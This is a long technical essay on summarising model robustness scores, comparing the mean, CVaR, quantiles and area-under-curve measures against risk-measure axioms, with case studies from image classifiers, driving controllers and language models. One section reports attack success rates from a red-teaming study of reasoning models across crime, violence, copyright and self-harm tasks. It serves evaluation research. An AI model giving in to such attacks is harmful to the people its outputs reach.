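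Sums of distances have no obvious meaning, but for coherent measures the axiom also covers averages. Under it, averaging two profiles earns no credit if both models struggle with the same photographs, since neither compensates for the other's weaknesses. That seems fair, and fixed weights are easier to publish and check. But neither point is strong enough to rule out the semideviation, which has the advantage that nobody has to choose a tail size.

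Even this narrower class is very large. On a test set of 10,000 equally weighted images, a spectral measure can have any declining sequence of 10,000 weights that add up to 1, which leaves 9,999 numbers to choose.

### Narrowing the family further

Some extra requirements are too strong because they leave the mean as the only possible Φ. For example, if a model has a distance of c on every photograph, raising the distance by t on half of the photographs and lowering it by t on the other half leaves the mean at c. Requiring Φ to stay at c as well, for all c and t, forces Φ to be the mean for every model when combined with the five axioms, even though the requirement sounds harmless.

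The scores 0, 2, 4 and 6 show why. By assumption, the profile 0, 0, 6, 6 gets 3, since it comes from c = 3 and t = 3. The scores 0, 2, 4 and 6 have at least as high a CVaR at every level, so they must get at least 3. The upper bound is also 3, so they get exactly 3. A similar comparison works for any other profile if t is large enough.

Liebrich proves a more general version, which requires neutrality towards only one pattern of gains and losses, provided it holds at every size. The earliest results of this kind, from 2004 and 2005, concerned insurance prices. They showed that if a convex pricing rule depends only on the distribution of a payoff, and at least one risky payoff has the same buying and selling price, the rule must charge the expected value with no safety margin. Similarly, any robustness measure stricter than the mean must give a lower value for every kind of imbalance once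 the imbalance is large enough.

A more useful requirement is that the measure never exceed a quantile the buyer chooses. If the buyer chooses the 20% quantile, the highest measure that meets this requirement and satisfies all five axioms is CVaR at 20%. Model A's two worst distances, for example, are 0 and 1. Replacing both with their average, 0.5, can't lower Φ, by the same shifting argument. The 20% quantile of the new profile is 0.5, so Φ must be at most 0.5 for that profile and hence for model A, whose CVaR is 0.5. Tasche reports the equivalent result for losses, that expected shortfall is the smallest law-invariant coherent measure that is never below value at risk. He credits Delbaen with showing that no smallest coherent measure with this property exists if law invariance is not required.

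Mao, Wang and Wu (2023), in *Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization*, single out CVaR and the quantile in a different way. An analyst with several candidate distributions can compute the risk under each and take the highest, or first combine them into one cautious distribution that is at least as risky as every candidate and compute the risk of that. Under suitable conditions, if the two procedures must agree, the only measure left is the quantile for one definition of "at least as risky" and CVaR for another. Requiring agreement is reasonable for a regulator who wants to publish a single stressed distribution for everyone to use, but it matters much less to a laboratory with one test set.

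The fair-coin axiom of Blier-Wong and colleagues leads instead to the optimized certainty equivalents, which exclude most spectral measures. The choice between these families depends on which extra requirement suits the application. Someone who chooses CVaR must still choose α, because the axioms hold at 1% as well as at 50%.

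## Which aggregations in use satisfy the axioms?

The mean, the worst case, CVaR and the entropic measure satisfy all five axioms. Robust accuracy, which benchmarks report most often, satisfies them only if each input's score is already a 0 or a 1. The other common summaries each fail at least one axiom.

The table covers the summaries from earlier sections and two new ones. The *trimmed mean* discards the same fixed share of scores from the bottom and the top, then averages the rest. The *area under the curve* is the area beneath a plot of robust accuracy against the budget, for budgets from 0 to some limit ε. The individual scores are distances except where a row specifies 0/1 scores.

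| Aggregation | Law invariance | Monotonicity | Normalisation | Convexity | Translation equivariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worst case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Median and other quantiles | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trimmed mean | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| CVaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entropic measure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
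| Mean − standard deviation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial severity | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Robust accuracy, from 0/1 scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the few shifts possible |
| Robust accuracy, from distances | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Area under the curve up to ε | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every row passes law invariance and normalisation, so the choice between these summaries depends on the other three axioms.

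### Medians, trimmed means and severity

The median fails convexity for the same reason as the 15% quantile. Suppose one model has distances of 0, 4 and 4 on three inputs, and another has 4, 0 and 4. Both medians are 4, but the averaged distances are 2, 2 and 4, and their median is 2. On a finite test set, a quantile satisfies convexity only if its level is low enough that the quantile equals the worst case.

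The median is nevertheless popular. The guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommend the mean or median distance as the most useful single number when an attack has no fixed budget. *RobFR* (2020), a benchmark for face recognition, reports the median distance and describes it as a measure of worst-case robustness. Although each distance records the most damaging perturbation of a single input, the median is not a worst case across inputs. It can be 4 even if the model gets 49% of the inputs wrong without any perturbation.

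A published median may also leave out some inputs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports the median *certified radius*, a distance within which a method guarantees that the prediction won't change. In one experiment, only 8% of inputs had a correct prediction with a certified radius of at least 0.05, yet the median radius was 0.139. If the median covered every input and errors counted as 0, it would be below 0.05. The calculation must either leave out some failures or count the radii of stable wrong answers as positive, so the table's result for the median may not apply to this one.

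The trimmed mean doesn't seem to be widely used in robustness evaluation, but it is appealing because a few mislabelled photographs can't affect it much. It is monotone because raising scores never lowers any value in the sorted list, and translation equivariant because adding c to every score raises every value in the list by c. Models E and F show that it fails convexity. Each scores 0 on a different input and 10 on the other nine, so discarding the lowest and highest scores leaves a trimmed mean of 10. Their averaged profile has two scores of 5 and eight of 10, and its trimmed mean is 75/8, or about 9.4.

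A trimmed mean does not satisfy all the axioms because it discards the lowest scores. Discarding only the highest 10% and averaging the rest gives the CVaR at 90%, which satisfies every axiom. Trimming the top also makes sense when an attack fails to find adversarial examples for some images and so overstates their distances.

Adversarial severity, the average distance among inputs that fail within a threshold, violates the most axioms in the table. Besides monotonicity, it violates convexity and translation equivariance. With a threshold of 1, distances of 0 and 1 give a severity of 0.5, and distances of 0 and 3 give 0. Averaging the two pairs gives distances of 0 and 2, which have a severity of 0, but convexity requires at least 0.25, the average of the two severities. Translation equivariance requires the severity to rise by 0.5 when 0.5 is added to every distance. Distances of 0 and 1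 become 0.5 and 1.5, so the second input no longer counts as a failure and the severity stays at 0.5.

*Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) uses "adversarial severity" in a second sense, for the ordinary mean distance over all inputs, which satisfies every axiom. The survey by Wang and colleagues keeps the original definition from Bastani and colleagues. Comparing published severities therefore requires checking which definition each paper used.

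Averages over changing subsets are still in use. *RRISE* (2026) reports the average certified radius among inputs on which the model's estimated confidence is between 50% and 75%. If a model becomes more confident about one of these inputs, that input can leave the subset, which can lower the average. *RRISE* sensibly advises readers to read the average alongside the share of inputs in the subset.

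### Robust accuracy under two readings

When scores are 0 or 1, robust accuracy is the mean score, so it has the mean's properties, including translation equivariance for the one shift this scale allows.

Now suppose the individual scores are distances. For a budget b, robust accuracy is

Φ(R) = P(R ≥ b),

the share of inputs with a distance of at least b. This is still law-invariant, monotone and, for any positive budget, normalised. But take a budget of 3 and two models with distances of 0 and 5 on two inputs, in opposite orders. Each has a robust accuracy of 50%. Their averaged distances are 2.5 and 2.5, which give 0%. This breaks not only convexity but also the weaker quasi-convexity, since the averaged profile gets less than either model.

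Averaging can also raise the percentage too much. If two models have distances of 2 and 4 in opposite orders, each again has 50%, but the averaged distances are 3 and 3, which give 100%. A change in distance affects the percentage only if it moves an input across the budget. Translation equivariance fails for the same reason. Adding 1 to every distance raises model A from 70% to 80% at a budget of 3, while model B stays at 100%.

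Both readings apply to the same networks and the same published percentage. In the first, the budget is part of the definition of success, so 0/1 scores contain everything that matters, while in the second it is one cut-off among many, so the percentage discards information. Which reading is appropriate depends on where the budget came from.

RobustBench, the leading public ranking of robust image classifiers, fixes one budget for each of its four tracks. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists their sizes:

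- CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255: 98 models.
- CIFAR-10, with a straight-line distance of up to 0.5 between the original and perturbed images: 20 models.
- CIFAR-100, with pixel changes of up to 8/255: 38 models.
- ImageNet, with pixel changes of up to 4/255: 30 models.

RobustBench records each model's accuracy on unperturbed images and its accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Research papers use the same convention. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) still compared ImageNet classifiers by their accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255.

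These budgets are poorly justified. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found no rigorous reason to use the common budget of 0.03 (roughly 8/255). The usual argument, that perturbations this small don't change an image's true label, would support other values too. A manufacturer that knows its sensor's largest error has a good reason to choose a particular budget, and can therefore treat robust accuracy as a mean of 0/1 scores. For a public ranking with a conventional budget, the distance reading seems fairer, and the failure of convexity is then a real weakness.

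The choice of budget affects the rankings. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recomputed AutoAttack rankings at ten budgets. With perturbations measured by straight-line distance, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places. With perturbations measured by the largest change to any pixel, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places.

Researchers have known about this problem for years, but evaluation habits have changed slowly. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reviewed 22 publications and found that only five considered an extensive range of budgets. Readers cannot calculate a mean distance, quantile or CVaR from the AutoAttack accuracies published in a ranking, because AutoAttack tests whether each image survives attack at one budget and returns no distances.

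### The area under the curve is a capped mean

One remedy is to plot robust accuracy against the budget and report the area under the curve. This area equals the mean of the distances after capping each one at the largest budget. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) proposes it to cover a wide range of perturbation sizes, and *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) uses a similar area to choose how much noise its method should add.

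To see why, start with one input whose distance is r. It counts as robust at every budget b up to r and at none beyond. If budgets run from 0 to ε, the input therefore contributes for a length of r if r is below ε, and for the full length ε otherwise:

∫₀^ε 1[r ≥ b] db = min(r, ε).

Robust accuracy at budget b is the average of 1[R ≥ b] over inputs. Averaging both sides over inputs gives

∫₀^ε P(R ≥ b) db = E[min(R, ε)].

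In the ten-input example, model A's robust accuracy is 90% for budgets up to 1, then 80%, 70%, 60% and 40% over the next four units. The area under this curve up to a budget of 5 is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 3.4. Capping A's distances at 5 gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 5, which also average 3.4. Model B has no distance above 5, so its area equals its mean distance, 3.5. B ranks higher by this measure, although A has the higher uncapped mean.

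The result in the table follows from the identity because the capped mean, as in the earlier example, fails only translation equivariance.

The identity also shows how finely a laboratory needs to space its budgets. If it tests budgets h apart and joins the points with straight lines, the estimated area is off by at most h/2, because robust accuracy never rises with the budget. With steps of 0.5, the capped mean is accurate to within 0.25, apart from any errors in the attacks.

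If ε is larger than every distance, the cap has no effect and the area is the ordinary mean. This applies to the Defense Optimality Index, which Scionis and colleagues propose as a ranking that needs no reference budget. For each image, they find the largest distance that any model in their collection achieves. These distances define an ideal model, and the index divides each model's area by the ideal model's.

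Every area extends to the budget at which even the ideal model fails on every image. No real model has a distance beyond that budget, so the index is the model's mean distance divided by a constant that all the models share, and it ranks the models by mean distance. Adding a stronger model can change the constant but not the order of the existing models. Apart from that change of scale, the index satisfies all five axioms, which makes it a better summary than robust accuracy at an arbitrary budget.

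The two summaries rank different CIFAR-10 models first. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the model labelled C6 came third with 66.5%, behind C4 and C19 with 67.8% each. On the index, C6 came first with 87.7, against 83.8 and 83.7 for the other two, so its mean distance was about 5% larger. The distances are upper bounds from attacks, so a stronger set of attacks could change the order.

### Other measures from the same curve

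The curve of robust accuracy contains the whole distribution of distances, so several summaries correspond to particular lengths or areas. For model A:

- The height at a budget of 3 is its robust accuracy, 70%.
- The width at a height of 75% is its 25% quantile, 2.
- The area below the curve and above a horizontal line at 75% is 0.25 times its CVaR at 25%, or 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.
- The total area is its mean, 4.0.

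The CVaR result follows from slicing the area horizontally. The width at height h is the quantile at level 1 − h. Adding up the widths at heights from 75% to 100% therefore adds up the quantiles at levels from 0 to 25%, and CVaR is the average of those quantiles.

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) compares three measures that these correspondences help to classify. The ROBY measure takes the range of perturbation sizes over which accuracy stays above a threshold and divides it by a fixed maximum size. Against worst-case attacks, the result is a quantile on another scale, so ROBY fails convexity.

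ARA is the area between the accuracy curve and the accuracy of random guessing. With ten classes, random guessing is right 10% of the time, so the area above that line is 0.9 times the CVaR, a financial risk measure, at 90%. ARA satisfies the axioms except for the factor of 0.9, which affects translation equivariance.

The third measure, *expected viable performance*, is the paper's own. It is the area under the curve up to the budget at which accuracy drops below a threshold τ, on the grounds that a classifier below that threshold is unusable. That budget is the 1 − τ quantile of the model's own distances, so by the area identity the measure is the mean of the distances capped at that quantile.

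Because this cap rises with the distances, the measure is translation equivariant, unlike the area up to a fixed ε. But it fails convexity. If the threshold is 85% and models E and F each keep 90% accuracy up to a budget of 10, each scores 9. Their averaged profile falls to 80% accuracy beyond a budget of 5, so it scores only 5.

This also explains why McCoppin and colleagues found that, with τ at 70%, a classifier trained against perturbations of size 0.5 scored better than classifiers trained against larger ones. They note that the larger training size would score higher under ARA. With that threshold, their measure caps every distance at the 30% quantile, so further gains on the most robust 70% of inputs don't raise it. ARA, with ten classes, still rises with gains on all but the most robust 10%.

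Dividing the curve by clean accuracy is more harmful. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) does this so that models with different clean accuracies all start at 1. By the area identity, the area under the divided curve is proportional to the average capped distance among correctly classified inputs, so it breaks monotonicity in the same way as any mean that leaves out misclassified inputs.

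### Mean distance and the GREAT Score

In *GREAT Score*, Li, Chen and Ho (2023) define the global robustness of a classifier as its expected distance to the nearest adversarial example, with misclassified inputs counting as 0. This is the mean in the first row of the table. They object to the usual practice of testing a fixed set of images because the set may not represent the population, so they draw new images from a generative model.

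Computing the true distances would be slow, so the GREAT Score averages quick estimates of them instead. To get each estimate, subtract the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong label from its confidence in the correct label, replace a negative gap with 0, and multiply by √(π/2), about 1.25. According to the paper's sample-size bound, about 32,000 generated images are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

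They present the score as a certified lower bound on the mean distance. Monotonicity would justify this if each estimate were a lower bound on its own input's distance, but the estimate depends only on the classifier's output at that input. A network can have full confidence in the correct label, which gives an estimate of 1.25, and still switch to another label at a distance of 0.01. The guarantee can hold only for networks whose confidence changes slowly enough as the image changes.

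The score also can't exceed 1.25, however far away the adversarial examples are, so it doesn't share all the properties of the mean it is meant to estimate. Its rankings were close to RobustBench's, with up to 2,000 times less computation on CIFAR-10, so it may be more useful for quick comparisons than for guarantees.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) criticises the use of the mean to evaluate randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. The more often the copies agree, the larger the radius the method can certify. Researchers usually report the mean radius, counting errors as 0. Of ten papers that customised their models and claimed the best results, eight used this mean, and seven relied on it without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

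Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a problem with two equally common classes. The first ignores its input and always gives the same label, so it is correct on half the inputs regardless of noise and wrong on the rest. The second gives the correct label on 90% of the noisy copies of every input. With 200 noisy copies per input, the first has a mean radius of 0.913 and the second has 0.909. With more copies, the first stays ahead, and its mean radius can grow without limit.

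No axiom rules this out, because the mean allows large distances on some inputs to make up for zeros on others. The individual score is also part of the problem, since raising the share of correct copies from 99% to 99.9% adds as much certified radius as raising it from 0 to 76%. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of that share instead of the mean radius. Even the mean share would rank these two classifiers sensibly, at 50% and 90%.

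### CVaR and an attacker with a shared budget

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, arrive at CVaR without starting from risk measures. They consider an attacker who can change the whole distribution of inputs, provided that the average distance moved is at most ε. The attacker may move some inputs a long way and leave others alone. (The least average movement needed to turn one distribution into another is called the Wasserstein distance.)

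The best strategy for the attacker is to start with the inputs that are easiest to fool. Making a share α of the population fail means moving the most fragile inputs, up to that share, as far as their nearest adversarial examples. Averaged over the whole population, the cost is α times the CVaR at level α. The attacker therefore can't push the error rate above α as long as

α × CVaR_α(R) ≥ ε.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that this condition is also necessary. Raising model A's error rate to 20% takes a budget of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, because one input is already wrong and another needs to move only 1 unit. The same budget raises model B's error rate to only about 3.3%. Model A does better only once the budget reaches about 3, when the attacker can make more than 85% of inputs fail for either model.

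They also prove that the classifier with the lowest worst-case error under a given ε is the one with the highest CVaR, at a level equal to that lowest error. The attacker's budget therefore determines the size of the tail, so nobody has to choose α separately. This gives CVaR a concrete security meaning, but only for an attacker who can trade effort on one input for effort on another. Robust accuracy is a better fit for an attacker who submits a single altered photograph and so has nothing to trade, because it allows a perturbation of up to ε on each input separately.

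For a very small budget, the best classifier makes the fewest errors and, among classifiers that tie, has the largest minimum distance on the inputs it classifies correctly. Because errors are compared first, a model can't gain by getting a difficult input wrong, even though that input is then left out of the minimum. But Ho-Nguyen and Wright point out that for most continuous distributions this minimum is 0 for every classifier. The ordinary worst case is also 0 for these distributions, so although it satisfies every axiom, it often can't distinguish between models.

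### A quantile over perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, also use a quantile and CVaR, but apply them to the perturbations of a single input. They draw random perturbations of each input and find the loss that only a small share of the perturbed inputs, such as 1%, exceed. They then average these losses over the inputs. The quantile is therefore part of the individual score, and the population-level measure is the mean, which passes every axiom.

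If each loss is 0 or 1, an input passes when at most 1% of perturbations fool the model. The measure is then the share of inputs that pass, which is again a mean of 0/1 scores. For training, Robey and colleagues replace the quantile with CVaR because it is easier to optimise and is never lower than the quantile. They still average the CVaRs over inputs.

The order of averaging and taking a quantile matters. Suppose nine photographs out of ten survive every perturbation and the tenth survives half of them. With a tolerance of 5%, nine photographs pass and the score is 90%. Calculating each photograph's survival probability first and then taking the 5% quantile over photographs gives 0.5. Only this second procedure can fail the convexity axiom for population-level measures.

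Their CIFAR-10 results also show how much the choice of individual score matters, even when every score is averaged over inputs. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, 88.55% of inputs withstood at least 99% of random perturbations with their training method, compared with 82.90% for the best alternative, a form of adversarial training. But only 0.71% of inputs withstood a deliberate attack with their method, compared with 50.02% for that alternative. Later work on random perturbations also averages over inputs. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, proves a lower bound on the average survival probability, which gives no guarantee for any particular group of inputs.

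## What changes in practice when a tail measure replaces the mean?

The mean and CVaR both satisfy all five axioms, so the axioms don't determine which one to use. Researchers have compared averages with tail measures on language models, driving controllers, satellite-image classifiers and drug-dosing models. Switching to the tail measure changed which system ranked first in some cases and hardly changed the ranking in others. Tail measures also need far more data than the mean for the same precision.

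### Language models on their worst prompts

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, compared 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three judge models, two of which were also among the 11, rated every response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. Each of these four dimensions gets a harm h between 0 and 1, and the four harms combine into a log-risk,

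L = −Σ log(1 − h),

where a tiny constant inside the logarithm keeps L finite when h is 1. L is a loss, so higher is worse. The main measure is the average of L over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of them. The table gives the five models with the lowest means. Its last column replaces L with a combined harm between 0 and 1, namely H = 1 − e^(−L).

| Model | Mean of L | CVaR of L, worst 5% | CVaR of H, worst 5% |
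|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 0.772 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 0.965 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 0.962 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 0.967 |

Ranking the models by the CVaR of L instead of its mean swaps Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and leaves the other nine in place. This swap is uncertain because the two models' 95% confidence intervals overlap on both measures. Both measures rank gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat seventh and eighth, although Abhishek and colleagues present this pair as a case where the tail changes the decision.

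They also conclude that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their figures don't support this. Whenever two models' CVaRs differ at least twofold, their means differ by a factor of at least 2.8.

The choice of judges and the way each response was scored affected the ranking more than the switch from the mean to CVaR. The published rank correlations imply how many of the 55 pairs formed by the 11 models each change reversed. Switching from the mean to CVaR reversed one pair, as did moving the tail from 5% to either 10% or 2.5%. Removing either the Claude judge or the Gemini judge reversed three, and scoring each response by its worst dimension instead of L reversed four. As with image classifiers, the choice of individual score deserves at least as much attention as the rule that summarises the scores.

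The last two rows of the table show the same problem as the earlier averaged embedding scores. H and L always rank responses in the same order, but Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lower CVaR of L and Qwen3-235B has the lower CVaR of H. Abhishek and colleagues treat both scores as meaningful only for ordering responses, so a quantile would be the safer summary.

### The worst tasks of reasoning models

A *worst-k* summary averages a model's results on its k worst tasks. For N equally weighted tasks, this is CVaR at level k/N, applied to task results instead of single inputs.

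In *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models on 30 tasks covering truthfulness, safety and efficiency. Their main comparison uses average rates, but they also list results for six models on four safety tasks: economic crime, violence, copyright violations and self-harm. Worst-k summaries are easy to calculate from those results. The figures below are attack success rates in percent, so lower is better.

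| Model | Average of four tasks | Worst two tasks | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.8 | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| DPSK-Qwen-14B | 70.1 | 81.0 | 97.1 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 70.7 | 72.5 | 73.5 |
| DeepMath-Zero | 71.3 | 86.3 | 94.3 |
| DPSK-LLaMA-70B | 71.8 | 86.9 | 94.3 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 75.8 | 87.7 | 97.1 |

DPSK-Qwen-14B has the second-best average but, narrowly, the worst result on a single task, because almost every attack in the copyright task succeeded. GLM-4-Z1-32B has nearly the same average and no comparable weakness on any task. A buyer who compared only the averages, and not the worst-task scores, would miss this important difference.

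Judging from the percentages, each task probably had only about 35 prompts. With so few, a model with a true rate of 70% on all four tasks would, by chance, show a worst rate of about 78% on average. This bias is too small to explain a rate of 97%, but it would grow with the number of tasks.

### Four lane-keeping controllers

In *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared four neural networks that steer a car through a double left turn in CARLA, a driving simulator. Two learned by imitating an expert controller. The other two used control barrier functions, which mark out a safe region and keep the car inside it. One network of each type received full information about the car's state, and the other received only part of it. The researchers ran each network 1,000 times with random starting positions and steering noise.

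They scored each run against five requirements. The score for the first is 2.25 metres minus the car's largest distance from the intended path, so a negative score means the car strayed too far. The networks with partial information never came first. The table compares the other two networks, listing the imitation network first, with the signs changed so that higher is better. Every figure is a lower bound that holds with 99% confidence.

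| Requirement | Mean | 15% quantile | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within 2.25 m of the path | 0.25 / 0.38 | 0.17 / −0.14 | −0.46 / −1.13 |
| The same, but only after 10 seconds | 0.25 / 0.81 | 0.17 / 0.94 | −0.46 / 0.79 |
| Settle within 1.25 m soon after the start | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.32 / −0.06 |
| Return promptly after straying beyond 1.25 m | −0.13 / −0.13 | −0.09 / 0.02 | −0.25 / −0.06 |
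| Turn back towards the path promptly | 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.47 | 0.13 / 0.32 |

(Some quantiles exceed the mean because the bound on the mean makes a larger allowance for sampling error.)

On the first requirement, the barrier network has the better mean, but a long tail of bad runs makes it worse than the imitation network at both the 5% and 15% quantiles. All the measures agree on the second and third requirements. On the fourth, the means are practically equal, while both quantiles favour the barrier network. On the fifth, the mean and the 5% quantile favour the barrier network, but the 15% quantile favours the imitation network, so two quantiles can also disagree.

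A simple success rate is enough to show the danger on the first requirement, without a tail measure. The imitation network stayed within the limit in 97.5% of runs and the barrier network in 86.3%, so the success rate favors the same network as the quantiles. Both networks met the fifth requirement in every run, so the success rate can't distinguish between them there.

Lindemann and colleagues also calculated CVaR at the 15% level for the first requirement, but dropped it because the bounds were too loose. For the imitation network, the bounds put CVaR between −1.44 and 2.35. The researchers had clipped all scores to between −1.25 and 2.25, so the bounds from a thousand runs did not narrow the range of possible CVaR values.

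### Satellite images and drug doses

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia) tests whether a tail measure can identify the model that will do best on future data. It evaluates four classifiers of land use in satellite images on images from 2013 or earlier, then checks the measure's choice against images from 2016 to 2018.

A second model, trained for this purpose, predicted the loss on each image from information such as its location and cloud cover, and the CVaR was taken over these predicted losses instead of the individual losses. This averages out chance variation in the losses on single images, so a high CVaR reflects a kind of image that the classifier handles poorly.

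| Classifier | Average loss, earlier images | Average loss, later images | Average loss, later images of Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

On the earlier images, DenseNet IRM did better than CLIP WiSE-FT on average loss, but CLIP WiSE-FT did better on the tail measure, by a margin that grew as the tail shrank. On the later images, CLIP WiSE-FT had a slightly lower overall loss than the other classifiers and did much better on images of Africa, where every classifier was least accurate.

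This is the most persuasive of the experiments because it checks the choice against what happened later. But it is a single success with four classifiers, and the researchers included CLIP WiSE-FT because earlier work had already found it robust. The experiment would be stronger if the tail measure had selected a model that nobody expected to do best.

In their second experiment, using a tail measure did not change the choice of model. They compared linear regression, ridge regression, random forests and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on predicting the right warfarin dose for 4,788 patients. Linear regression matched the more complex methods both on average and on the worst 5% of patients, so a hospital could keep the simplest model with more confidence. Every method still did poorly on the worst 5%, with a loss up to six times the average.

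### Do the experiments support the axioms?

A change in ranking neither confirms nor refutes an axiom. The mean and CVaR both satisfy all five axioms, so when their rankings differ, the question is how much weight the tail should get. The CARLA comparison does involve an axiom, because quantiles violate convexity and the mean doesn't, but the two also weight bad runs differently. Testing whether convexity is useful would require comparing the quantile and CVaR at the same level on many models and checking which better predicts later failures.

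The tail measure in the satellite experiment is not law invariant. If two images from different regions exchange their losses, the distribution of losses stays the same, but the predicted losses change, and the result can change too. So the only tail measure here that researchers checked against later data used information about *which* inputs failed.

Monotonicity and translation equivariance make it possible to bound how much riskier a controller could become when it moves from a simulator to a real vehicle, just as they limited the effect of errors in individual distances. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) bounds this increase using the distance between the simulated and real trajectories.

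### How much data a tail needs

With 1,000 test inputs, CVaR at the 1% level is the average of the ten smallest distances. Suppose 0.5% of a population has distance 0 and the rest has distance 10, so the true CVaR at 1% is 5. A test set of 1,000 contains five zeros on average, and each extra zero lowers the estimated CVaR by 1. The estimate falls between 1 and 8 in about 93% of test sets. Its standard error is about 2.2, compared with 0.022 for the mean. Reducing the CVaR estimate's standard error to 0.5 would take about 20,000 inputs.

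The same thing happens on real data, but the effect is smaller. For Llama 3.1 405B, the worst model in the SHARP comparison, the 95% interval extends about 7% either side of the estimate for the mean and about 20% for CVaR at 5%.

Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* that the error in CVaR can grow in proportion to 1/α, where α is the fraction of cases in the tail, so halving that fraction can double the error. They also prove that no estimation method can avoid this without stronger assumptions about the losses.

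The estimated CVaR of robustness scores is also slightly too high on average. A population is like a pool of many possible test sets, and as shown earlier, the CVaR of a pool is never above the average of the separate CVaRs.

The worst case is even harder to estimate. The lowest score in a test set can't be below the population's worst case, so any error makes the worst case look better than it is. With a sample of 1,000, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of the population scores below the sample minimum, but those inputs could score as low as 0. A lower bound above 0 needs a further assumption, such as a limit on how much the score can differ between similar inputs.

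### Convexity against resistance to outliers

Statisticians use "robust" in a third sense, for estimates that a few bad data points can't move much. Frank Hampel called an estimate *qualitatively robust* if a small change in the distribution that generates the data causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimates. A change to the data's distribution can count as small even if it moves a tiny share of the data arbitrarily far away.

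Cont, Deguest and Scandolo proved in 2010 that no law-invariant coherent risk measure is robust in this sense, as Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012) recount in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*. Value at risk is essentially robust but not subadditive. A bank that wants a law-invariant measure therefore has to choose between rewarding diversification and resisting outliers.

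The five axioms imply that Φ never exceeds the mean. If a share ε of inputs scores −κ, the mean drops by roughly εκ. As κ grows, the mean and Φ both fall without limit, however small ε is. This holds for the entropic measure as well as the coherent ones.

Krätschmer and colleagues make two objections to Hampel's definition. First, two distributions can be close by his standard and still have completely different tails, so a robust measure has to ignore most of what happens in the tail. After the financial crisis, this looked dangerous in a risk measure. Second, the definition divides measures into just two classes and classifies even the ordinary mean as non-robust, so anyone who rejects CVaR on these grounds would also have to stop reporting averages.

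Their alternative treats robustness as a matter of degree. They use a stricter definition of closeness, which also requires two distributions to have similar tails. The more weight the comparison has to put on the tails before a risk measure responds smoothly, the less robust the measure is. They express this as an index from 0, for full sensitivity to the tail, to infinity, for robustness in Hampel's sense. This seems more useful, since a buyer can then weigh some sensitivity to bad data against some attention to rare failures.

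The conflict is much milder for distances, which can't fall below 0 and so escape the unlimited contamination that Shapiro and Li describe. If all scores lie between 0 and M, changing a share ε of them moves CVaR by at most

Mε/α.

With M = 10 and α = 5%, mislabelling 1% of the photographs can lower CVaR by at most 2, which is the drop from 10 to 8 in the earlier example. But a single photograph with distance 0 lowers the worst case from 10 to 0.

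Quantiles aren't always stable either. Suppose 4.9% of photographs have distance 0 and the rest have distance 10. The 5% quantile is 10. If the share of zeros rises to 5.1%, the quantile drops to 0, while CVaR at 5% only falls from 0.2 to 0. A quantile resists outliers well as long as the share of bad inputs isn't close to the chosen level.

### When one observation changes the decision

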